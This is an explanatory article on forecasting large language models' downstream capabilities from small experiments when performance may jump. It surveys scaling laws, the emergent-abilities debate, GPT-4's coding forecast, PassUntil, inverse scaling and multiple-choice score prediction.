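# Forecasting the capabilities of large AI models from small experiments when performance may jump

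## The forecasting problem and three kinds of jump

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The biggest ones cost so much that a developer can usually train them only once. So the developer first trains many small models, measures how they improve with size, and extends the trend to the large model it plans to build, called the target model. This works well over a wide range for the average error in predicting the next piece of text, but often fails for particular skills. On some tests, every small model scores zero or no better than guessing, while larger models do well. Since 2022, researchers have argued about what these jumps are and whether developers could use small experiments to anticipate them. The interest is partly commercial and partly about safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of models that suddenly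 become able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities at a certain scale.

### Compute, parameters, tokens and loss

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and N is the number of them. Training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of language model, C is close to 6ND. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

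Pretraining loss is the average error in next-token prediction. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

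L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

A scaling law is a fitted formula like this one that relates loss or another score to compute, parameters or data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. More compute can't bring the loss below E. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Both penalties shrink smoothly with diminishing returns. With an exponent of one third, for instance, a model needs eight times the parameters to halve its size penalty.

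The formula's main use is to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives a best N that grows as C^(b/(a+b)). The fitted a and b are nearly equal, so parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ in size, data and loss, so compute alone is a simplified measure of scale.

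The published constants need some care. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original plots and found that the first fit had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the printed values. Error ranges as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 experiments. The refit agreed with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used, so these problems affect the constants more than the general conclusions.

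The extrapolation factor measures how far a forecast reaches. It is the target model's training compute divided by that of the largest model used to make the forecast. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to choose the size and amount of training text for a model trained with 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of 192. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, had been trained with the same compute. The forecast favoured a model about a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as much text. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. But they had forecast only how best to divide the compute between model size and text. Their formula has no term for exam scores, and Chinchilla's 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was measured after training.

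Even for the loss, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs held out to test it.

Here, a model's deployment scale means the training scale of the released model, not the number of people who use it. Forecasting which rare behaviours will appear over a very large number of user queries is a different problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and report forecasts for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested.

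### Why a smooth loss can hide a sudden skill

The loss is an average over all the tokens in the text, and most skills affect only a small fraction of them. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model that had been guessing among ten digits learns to add. Its loss on those tokens falls from about 2.3 to nearly zero, but the overall loss falls by only about 0.0000023, which is too small to see on a plot. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are far easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

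In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a theory. They suppose that a network learns discrete chunks of knowledge, in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text. If those frequencies follow a power law, with a few chunks used very often and many used rarely, then the total loss also falls as a power law, even though the network learns each chunk all at once. The theory's prediction held on toy datasets, but they describe the match for real language models as tentative.

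Some direct evidence also comes from a study, cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that didn't show in the average. The paper cautions that a sudden gain on one task doesn't establish that the model acquired one reusable computation, since several partial gains could produce the same curve.

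A developer can forecast the loss very accurately and still know little about how the model will do on a downstream task, meaning a test of something the model can do, such as answering questions or writing code. This is because the loss law predicts only the average loss, not which skills will improve to produce the next reduction.

### The 2022 definition

The dispute took its present form in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, the score on such an ability stays at a floor until it begins to rise clearly at a scale called the threshold. The floor is the score of a model without the ability, which is chance level on a multiple-choice test and zero when the model must write its own answer.

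One of their examples is a set of arithmetic problems covering three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* gives GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition alone: under 1 percent for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion, and 80 percent at 175 billion.

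Those last two models are the only points on the steep part of the curve. OpenAI's original report, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), already noted the large gain between them. According to the compute figures in Wei and colleagues, the larger model used about 13 times as much compute as the smaller. There is no GPT-3 model between them, so we can't tell whether the score rose steadily or jumped.

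Wei and colleagues concluded from their definition that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating the scores of smaller models, but this claim is separate from the definition. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, distinguish sharpness (how fast the score rises) from unpredictability (whether anyone could have said beforehand where the rise would occur). A sharp rise might be predictable from some other measurement, and a gradual rise might still be a surprise if all the available models are too small to show the start of it.

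### Three kinds of jump

At least three different things go by the name of discontinuity, and they call for different experiments.

A scoring-rule jump is caused by how the test is scored. The model improves steadily, but the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, so a long stretch of improvement doesn't raise the score. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most reported jumps are of this type. CSET notes that this argument is less useful for forecasting because researchers devised the smoother measures after they had seen the jumps. It isn't obvious what the smooth measure would be for a task like planning a biological attack.

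In a steep but continuous rise, the capability itself improves quickly over a narrow range of scale, and a finer measure shows the same bend. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marking on MMLU with the model's probability for the correct option. Performance still rose sharply only after pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists other tasks where performance jumps even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. Calling these rises continuous is partly an assumption, since a steep slope and a literal step look identical when the tested models are far apart in scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) addresses this by defining a candidate for emergence through a limit,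 where every finite curve is smooth but the curve they approach has a sharp change.

Split outcomes arise when training runs of the same size, on the same data, fall into two groups, one that has learned the skill and one that hasn't. The runs differ only in the seed, the random numbers that set a run's starting weights and the order of its data. As scale grows, the share of successful runs may rise gradually, even though any single run looks like all or nothing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found such splits, which persisted under continuous measures. They also point out that the pattern had gone unrecorded because scaling plots usually show one run per size.

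With only one run per model size, all three kinds of jump can look the same. The table below shows this with invented data. The task is an addition problem with a 20-digit answer, and an answer is marked correct only if every digit is right.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Exact-answer score of the one run (%) | Digits right, if the scoring rule makes the jump (%) | Digits right, if the skill itself rises steeply (%) | Runs that learn the skill, if outcomes split (out of 100) |
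|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0 | 65 | 10 | 15 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 82 | 12 | 35 |
| 10²¹ | 36 | 95 | 42 | 60 |
| 10²² | 82 | 99 | 84 | 90 |

A conventional experiment would record only the second column, which is consistent with any of the other three. In the scoring-rule column, the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily, and raising it to the twentieth power gives the exact-answer scores (0.82 to the twentieth is about 0.02, and 0.95 to the twentieth is about 0.36). In the steep-rise column, the model either works out the whole sum or guesses, and guessing gets one digit in ten right. In the last column, the recorded runs at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP happened to fail and the two larger runs happened to succeed. The scores of successful runs also improved with scale.

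Suppose the developer has only the first three rows and wants to predict the last, an extrapolation factor of 100. If the scoring rule causes the jump, counting correct digits solves most of the problem, because 40, 65 and 82 form a trend the developer can extend. If the outcomes split, training each small model many times gives 0, 15 and 35 successes, which supports a forecast of the odds that a large run will succeed, but not of its score. A steep rise is the hardest to forecast, because counting digits gives 10, 10 and 12, repeating the runs gives much the same, and the developer has little basis for predicting 84. Real cases may also mix the three, for instance when an all-or-nothing test exaggerates a rise that was already steep.

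### What a forecast can answer

Small experiments could be used to predict four things about a capability: whether it will appear, at what scale, how steeply it will improve, and what level it will reach. A method can predict one of these well and be useless for the rest.

It is hard to tell from a flat performance curve whether a capability will ever appear. Wei and colleagues describe a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even though Chinchilla, the larger training run, used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that GPT-3's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, then scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times Chinchilla's compute. Other tasks may be so unlike anything in the training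 data that no amount of scale helps, and their curves would have looked the same as this one before PaLM.

The scale at which a jump occurs is also hard to predict. On six tasks with a jump, Wei and colleagues found that the model's loss on the correct answers improved even while its score had not yet risen, but they say this didn't let them predict where the jump would come. The threshold also depends on the training recipe. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance where GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more parameters and more training compute did not. Better data or differences in architecture may explain this, but nobody ran the expensive comparison needed to find out. A forecast such as "this appears at 10²³ FLOP" therefore holds, at best, for models built in the same way as the small ones used to make it.

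Steepness determines how much notice a developer gets between the first weak successes and a reliable skill. If the whole rise happens within a tenfold increase in compute, and the developer scales up by that much for its next model, there may be no intermediate model that shows it. The final level of performance is a separate unknown, because an ability can appear and then stop improving. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the smaller Gopher models did no better than chance and the largest scored a little over 20 percentage points above it. That score is well above the threshold but still far too low for one to trust the model to answer truthfully.

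## GPT-4's coding score: forecasting from very small success rates

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains forecasts, made from much smaller models, of GPT-4's loss and of how often it would solve short programming problems. The coding forecast matters more here because it concerns a downstream task on which small models nearly always fail.

### What OpenAI predicted

To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI fitted the curve aC^b + c to the losses of smaller models, where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. The small models each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and reports that the final loss matched it closely.

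The coding test was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the start of a function and a description of what the function should do, and an answer counts only if it passes every one of several automatic tests. A model can write a different answer each time it tries, so on each problem it has a pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. OpenAI found that the pass rates of its small models roughly followed a power law in compute:

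−mean[ln(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

The mean is over a chosen set of problems, and α and k are fitted positive constants. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer.

For example, suppose a small model has a pass rate of 0.1 percent on every problem, which makes the left side of the formula 6.9. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the left side by 30 percent. Its next three values are 4.8, 3.4 and 2.4, which correspond to pass rates of 0.8, 3.4 and 9 percent. On an ordinary plot of pass rate against compute, the first two or three models seem to score zero and the last seems to jump. If the developer instead plots the left side against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the points lie on a straight line that it can extend to larger models. Small errors in the slope add up, though. If each step cut the left side by 35 percent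 instead of 30, the last model's pass rate would be 15 percent instead of 9.

The real forecast extrapolated by a factor of at least 1,000. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report includes a graph for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result was very close to the fitted line. OpenAI says the predictions were almost as good for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

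### The omitted problems and the missing numbers

The formula can't use a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI says that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so it kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It suspects that the same law holds for the remaining problems. The omission matters because a developer worried about sudden capabilities would most want forecasts for the problems that small models never solve.

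The forecast also used a different measure from the score people usually quote, which is an ordinary average of pass rates. By that average, GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval, and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 48.1 percent. The formula instead averages the logarithms of the pass rates, which gives much more weight to the problems a model finds hardest. If a model's pass rates on two problems are 90 percent and 0.1 percent, the ordinary average is 45 percent, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3 percent. Sorting problems by difficulty narrows this gap within each group, but the report still gives no forecast of the 67 percent score.

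Outsiders can't refit the curve, calculate the error or confirm the factor of 1,000 from what OpenAI published. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The report also omits α, k, the number of samples per problem and the registered predictions for the five groups without a graph. Outsiders can still test whether the same kind of law works on models they train themselves, and several groups have done so.

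### Why the logarithm helps

Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that most reported jumps come from the scoring rule, supply a reason to expect a law of this shape. They start with a loss per token that falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss per token = (c/N)^a

Because this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, p equals exp(−(c/N)^a). Now suppose, as with the 20-digit sums earlier, that the test gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the product of L equal probabilities:

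exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

For a 10-token answer, p = 0.5 gives an accuracy of about 0.1 percent, p = 0.9 gives 35 percent, and p = 0.99 gives 90 percent.

Taking the negative logarithm undoes this distortion:

−ln(accuracy) ≈ L × (c/N)^a

For the three values of p above, the left side is 6.9, 1.05 and 0.10, which is ten times the loss per token in each case. So if the loss follows a power law, the logarithm of the pass rate does too, with the same exponent. On a log-log plot, a longer answer raises the line without changing its slope. OpenAI's formula has the same form, with compute in place of parameters.

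Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, and they defend it only as an approximation that reproduces the observed curves. When a model adds two numbers, for instance, one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, more answers are completely right than p^L implies. Suppose a model gets every token right in 90 percent of its ten-token answers and every token wrong in the rest. Then p = 0.9, but its accuracy is 90 percent rather than the 35 percent that p^L gives. The derivation also assumes that every token is equally hard. It fits programming even less well, because many different programs can solve the same problem. The argument makes OpenAI's formula plausible, but it doesn't prove that the formula holds for code.

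### Experiments behind the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's paid service, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers with four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger. They rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By that measure, performance improved gradually with size.

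They also kept the all-or-nothing score and generated more test questions. On the larger test, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. This experiment is closest to what OpenAI did, because it keeps the same definition of success and only makes the measurement more precise.

On BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a hand-labelled list appeared under just two scoring rules, exact string match and a right-or-wrong mark for multiple choice. They also produced artificial jumps in image models. One family of small networks got steadily better at compressing and rebuilding pictures, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the experimenters counted only pictures whose error fell below a cutoff.

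These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump and that it did so in some well-known cases. Other jumps may have different causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### The case for scoring whole answers

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for how much credit 37 deserves would be arbitrary. He adds that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the exact-match score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, similarly object that a smoother measure doesn't explain the sudden rise in the measure people want to predict.

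This is a good objection to edit distance but a weaker one to the pass rate. The pass rate measures how often the model produces a complete solution, with no credit for partly working programs. Taking the logarithm only stretches the scale so that one can see the difference between 1 success in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

CSET objected that researchers devised the smoother measures after seeing the jumps. That objection applies to edit distance too, but not to OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, because OpenAI registered its predictions before it knew the result.

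Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts much of the mirage argument but still expects surprises. The blog post compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a long series of steps to go right. Researchers could measure progress on each step, but they often don't know how to divide a task into steps before some model has solved it.

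Wei gives another example of a jump that still appears on a continuous measure. When models write words in the phonetic alphabet, the curve of loss against model size bends sharply.

### How many samples a rare success needs

Measuring a very low pass rate takes many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, 100 attempts will all fail 99 percent of the time. A tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. For any low pass rate, the number of attempts needed for that 95 percent chance is about 3 divided by the rate.

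| Pass rate | Chance that 100 samples show no success | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | about 300,000 |

If small models solved each of the 164 HumanEval problems only once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need nearly five million programs from each model. One success also gives only a crude estimate of the success rate. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percent takes around 100 successes, or a million samples per problem.

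Short programs are cheap to generate and check, but longer tasks are not. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack, in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute runs, costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At the lower price, 30,000 attempts would cost $90 million. The small models in a forecast would cost less per attempt, but many dangerous capabilities involve long tasks like this one, for which repeated sampling may be too expensive.

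### PassUntil

Hu and colleagues built a public version of OpenAI's approach. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to each problem until r of them have passed, where r may be as low as 1 or 2. If this takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Sampling stops at 10,000 samples for HumanEval and 100,000 for the other tests, even if fewer than r answers have passed.

The estimate r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable. It is very noisy with so few successes. If sampling stops at the first success, it is also too high on average, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about nine times the true rate. A problem with that pass rate would also have about a 37 percent chance of showing no success before sampling reached the cap of 10,000.

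Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. The models had between 0.03 billion and 2.4 billion parameters, not counting parameters that only represent the vocabulary. They used the six smaller models in each series to forecast the pass rate of the largest, and they did this in two ways. The simpler method fitted one curve to the average pass rate on the whole test. The other fitted a separate curve to each problem and averaged the predictions.

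Separate curves make sense because problems improve at different speeds. In the code series, one HumanEval problem went from a pass rate of 0.4 percent in the smallest model to 80 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Another had no successes in the three smallest models and reached only 0.8 percent. An average over both mostly reflects the easy one and becomes misleading once the easy one is near 100 percent.

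Some problems had too few successes to fit a separate curve for each. For these, Hu and colleagues used the loss on a reference solution. They estimated from easier problems how that loss relates to the pass rate, extrapolated the loss to the 2.4-billion-parameter model, and converted it into a predicted pass rate.

| Test and training data | Measured pass rate at 2.4 billion parameters (%) | Forecast with a curve per problem (%) | Forecast with one curve for the test (%) |
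|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990 | 5.987 | 6.550 |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279 | 4.402 | 5.191 |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346 | 0.352 | 0.377 |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261 | 0.311 | 0.238 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 0.05 percent error in the top row, which is relative to the measured pass rate and is the best of four results. The same method gave forecasts for the other three tests that were too high by 3, 2 and 19 percent. The simpler fit was more accurate on Emoji Movie, where the model must name a film from a row of emojis.

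The forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model in the fit had 1.54 billion parameters and 30.8 billion training tokens, and the target model had 2.45 billion parameters and 49 billion tokens. If training compute is estimated as six times parameters times tokens, the forecast extrapolated by a factor of only about 2.5, compared with at least 1,000 for GPT-4. PassUntil provides convincing evidence that small models make measurable progress where an ordinary test would record zero, but much weaker evidence that forecasts can work across several orders of magnitude of compute.

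When success rates are this small, lucky guesses also start to matter. Some of the films had common words as titles, such as "It", which a model could produce by accident. Pass rates on those items didn't depend much on model size, so Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 films. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because a random guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

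### Tasks that speed up

Even with fine measurement, some tasks didn't follow the law. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as writing a date with exclamation marks between its parts. On five, improvement sped up as models grew, so a line through the smaller models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries. The results come from only 20 questions per task, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

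Hu and colleagues call this pattern accelerated emergence. The need to get many steps right can't explain it. They prove that if each step of a task follows the power law at its own rate, the success rate for the whole task either follows the law or improves more slowly than the law predicts. The easy steps produce quick gains at first, and then the hardest step slows improvement on the whole task.

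Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms, or circuits, that can each solve the task. A circuit that works poorly in small models but improves quickly with size could overtake the one behind the early successes. A curve based on two such circuits fitted the data better than the standard law, though they describe their test of the idea as superficial. If they are right, a forecast could track the early successes accurately and still miss the jump, because a different circuit would produce it.

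### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested such a law outside OpenAI. They used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their formula adds a constant to the power law, so that performance can level off below 100 percent, and takes the logarithm of the average pass rate rather than the average of the logarithms. They set aside the result of the largest training run, which took 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, and tried to predict it from smaller runs.

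The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The error then settled at around 10 percent of the negative log pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5 percent, an error of that size would put the forecast between 3.7 and 6.7 percent. When a problem counted as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30. This is the closest public test of the same kind of law, and the factor of 100 is about a tenth of the 1,000 that OpenAI reported. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the task and training recipe were different and many of the Pythia data points came from unfinished training runs.

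A forecast from Apple extrapolates over a smaller range of compute. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the negative logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute, using runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and then predicted held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval, or 5 percent of the score. On LBPP, another programming test, the relative error was 13 percent. This was a backtest rather than a prediction registered in advance, because the researchers already had the held-out results. They also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. The forecast therefore applies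 only after accuracy has begun to rise and doesn't predict how much compute it takes for the rise to begin.

van Adrichem and colleagues work with models that are still near the floor. They avoid massive sampling by making the test easier in small steps until weak models begin to succeed. In one version, a stronger model helps the tested model choose each word, while reading a worked solution to the problem. The experimenters can turn this help up or down, and accuracy rises smoothly as they do so. They then fit a single formula to accuracy as a function of both compute and help, and use it to predict a large model's score with the help set to zero.

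Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a set of openly available models trained with the same recipe at different compute budgets. Without help, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP solved only 0.5 to 2 percent of GSM8K problems. Using models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's score of 25.9 percent to within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. They extrapolated across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, as OpenAI did in its coding forecast, but their data and code are public.

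This was also a backtest on a single set of pretrained models. It relied on repeated training runs, and with only one run per budget for most model sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires a correct worked solution for every problem, and this version needs a helper that can make good use of one. Both are easy to find for a school mathematics test, but may not be for a dangerous capability that no existing model has.

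### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI also reported a task on which results from small models suggested the wrong trend. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks where larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the 11 tasks that the contest found. In one of them, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds at the time. Suppose a man accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10, and he wins. The correct answer is that he shouldn't have taken the bet.

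The examples that come before the question make it difficult. In all of them, good bets win and bad bets lose. The examples are correct, but they also fit a simpler, wrong rule that a bet was good if it won. A model that learns this rule will fail when a good bet loses or a bad bet wins.

Accuracy on this task fell as OpenAI's earlier models got larger, and then GPT-4 reversed the trend. Wei considers this a great example of emergence and doubts that any change of metric would make it look smooth or predictable. The small models succeeded often enough to measure, so more sampling would only have confirmed the decline. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval can't describe such a curve, because with positive constants it always predicts improvement.

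*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already found that trends like this could reverse. On several of the contest's tasks, performance fell and then recovered in larger models. But in many of those cases the largest model still did no better than the smallest, so the recovery gave little idea of how well an even larger model would score. *Inverse Scaling* also reports that performance first improved with scale and then got worse on a contest task about prompt injection, where the input contains instructions the model should ignore.

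*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tried the contest's tasks on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and most of them answered the hindsight neglect questions almost perfectly.

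## Multiple-choice tests that stay at chance before they rise

Multiple-choice results are hard to forecast with the methods described so far, because lucky guesses hide a model's first real successes. A model that knows the answers to 1 percent of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score 25.75 percent on average, against 25 percent for a model that only guesses. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test with 1,172 questions, luck typically moves a guessing model's score by about 1.3 points in either direction. A tester would need roughly 13,000 questions to tell the two models apart with any confidence.

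Forecasters have therefore looked for a measure that starts to improve before accuracy does. The obvious candidate is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. This probability rises steadily with scale, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will choose that answer.

### From the loss to a marked answer

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation that turns a model's loss into a test score, using five families of public models and 12 multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 would mean that every increase in compute raises the score.

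The calculation starts from the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC-Challenge, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Converting the logarithm into an ordinary probability doesn't change a rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order.

The next step discards the probability the model gave to any text other than the listed options and rescales the rest to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The last step takes the option with the largest share as the model's answer and marks it right or wrong, which lowers the correlations again. Replacing the mark with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, didn't restore the correlation lost in rescaling.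 Across the other tests and model families, the correlations fell in the same order in more than 80 percent of the comparisons.

The rescaling does so much damage because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.10, one wrong option 0.09, and the other two 0.03 each. A larger model raises the right option to 0.15 but raises the most likely wrong option from 0.09 to 0.20.

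| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.10 | 0.15 | better |
| Loss on the right option | 2.30 | 1.90 | better |
| Right option's share among the four | 40% | 37% | worse |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0.65 | worse |
| Marked answer | right | wrong | worse |

A forecast of the loss could be exactly right for both models here without showing that the larger one fails the question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute increases. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

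These fluctuations don't cancel out over a long test, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only when one of them is close to overtaking the right option. The average probability of all wrong options is a poor guide to the probability of the strongest one on a particular question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but they leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

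### Two-step forecasts and the OLMo ladder

A two-step forecast predicts a loss from the scale of training and then converts that loss into a test score. Meta used one to predict how Llama 3, its 2024 family of models, would score on one test, ARC-Challenge. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta first related training compute to the loss on correct answers, adjusted for their length, and then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy.

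Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried the approach on eight tests and reported the error on each. They estimated that earlier forecasts, including Llama 3's, used at least 5 percent of the target model's compute, and they aimed to use less. Their targets were two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion.

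The forecast came from a "ladder" of 16 small models. Models of four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters) were each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder used 3.2 percent as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter target and 1.3 percent as much as the larger target. The biggest ladder run used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolated compute by factors of roughly 80 and 200.

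The first step takes the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for pretraining loss and fits it to the task loss, L, which is the loss on the right answers to the test divided by their length in bytes. The second step is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = u − v/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

When the loss is high, accuracy is near its floor, u − v. As the loss falls past L₀, accuracy rises, and k sets how steeply. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the first formula to the 16 finished models and the second to about 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They also added an artificial point at zero loss and 100 percent accuracy to keep the fitted curve reasonable on tests that the small models could barely do.

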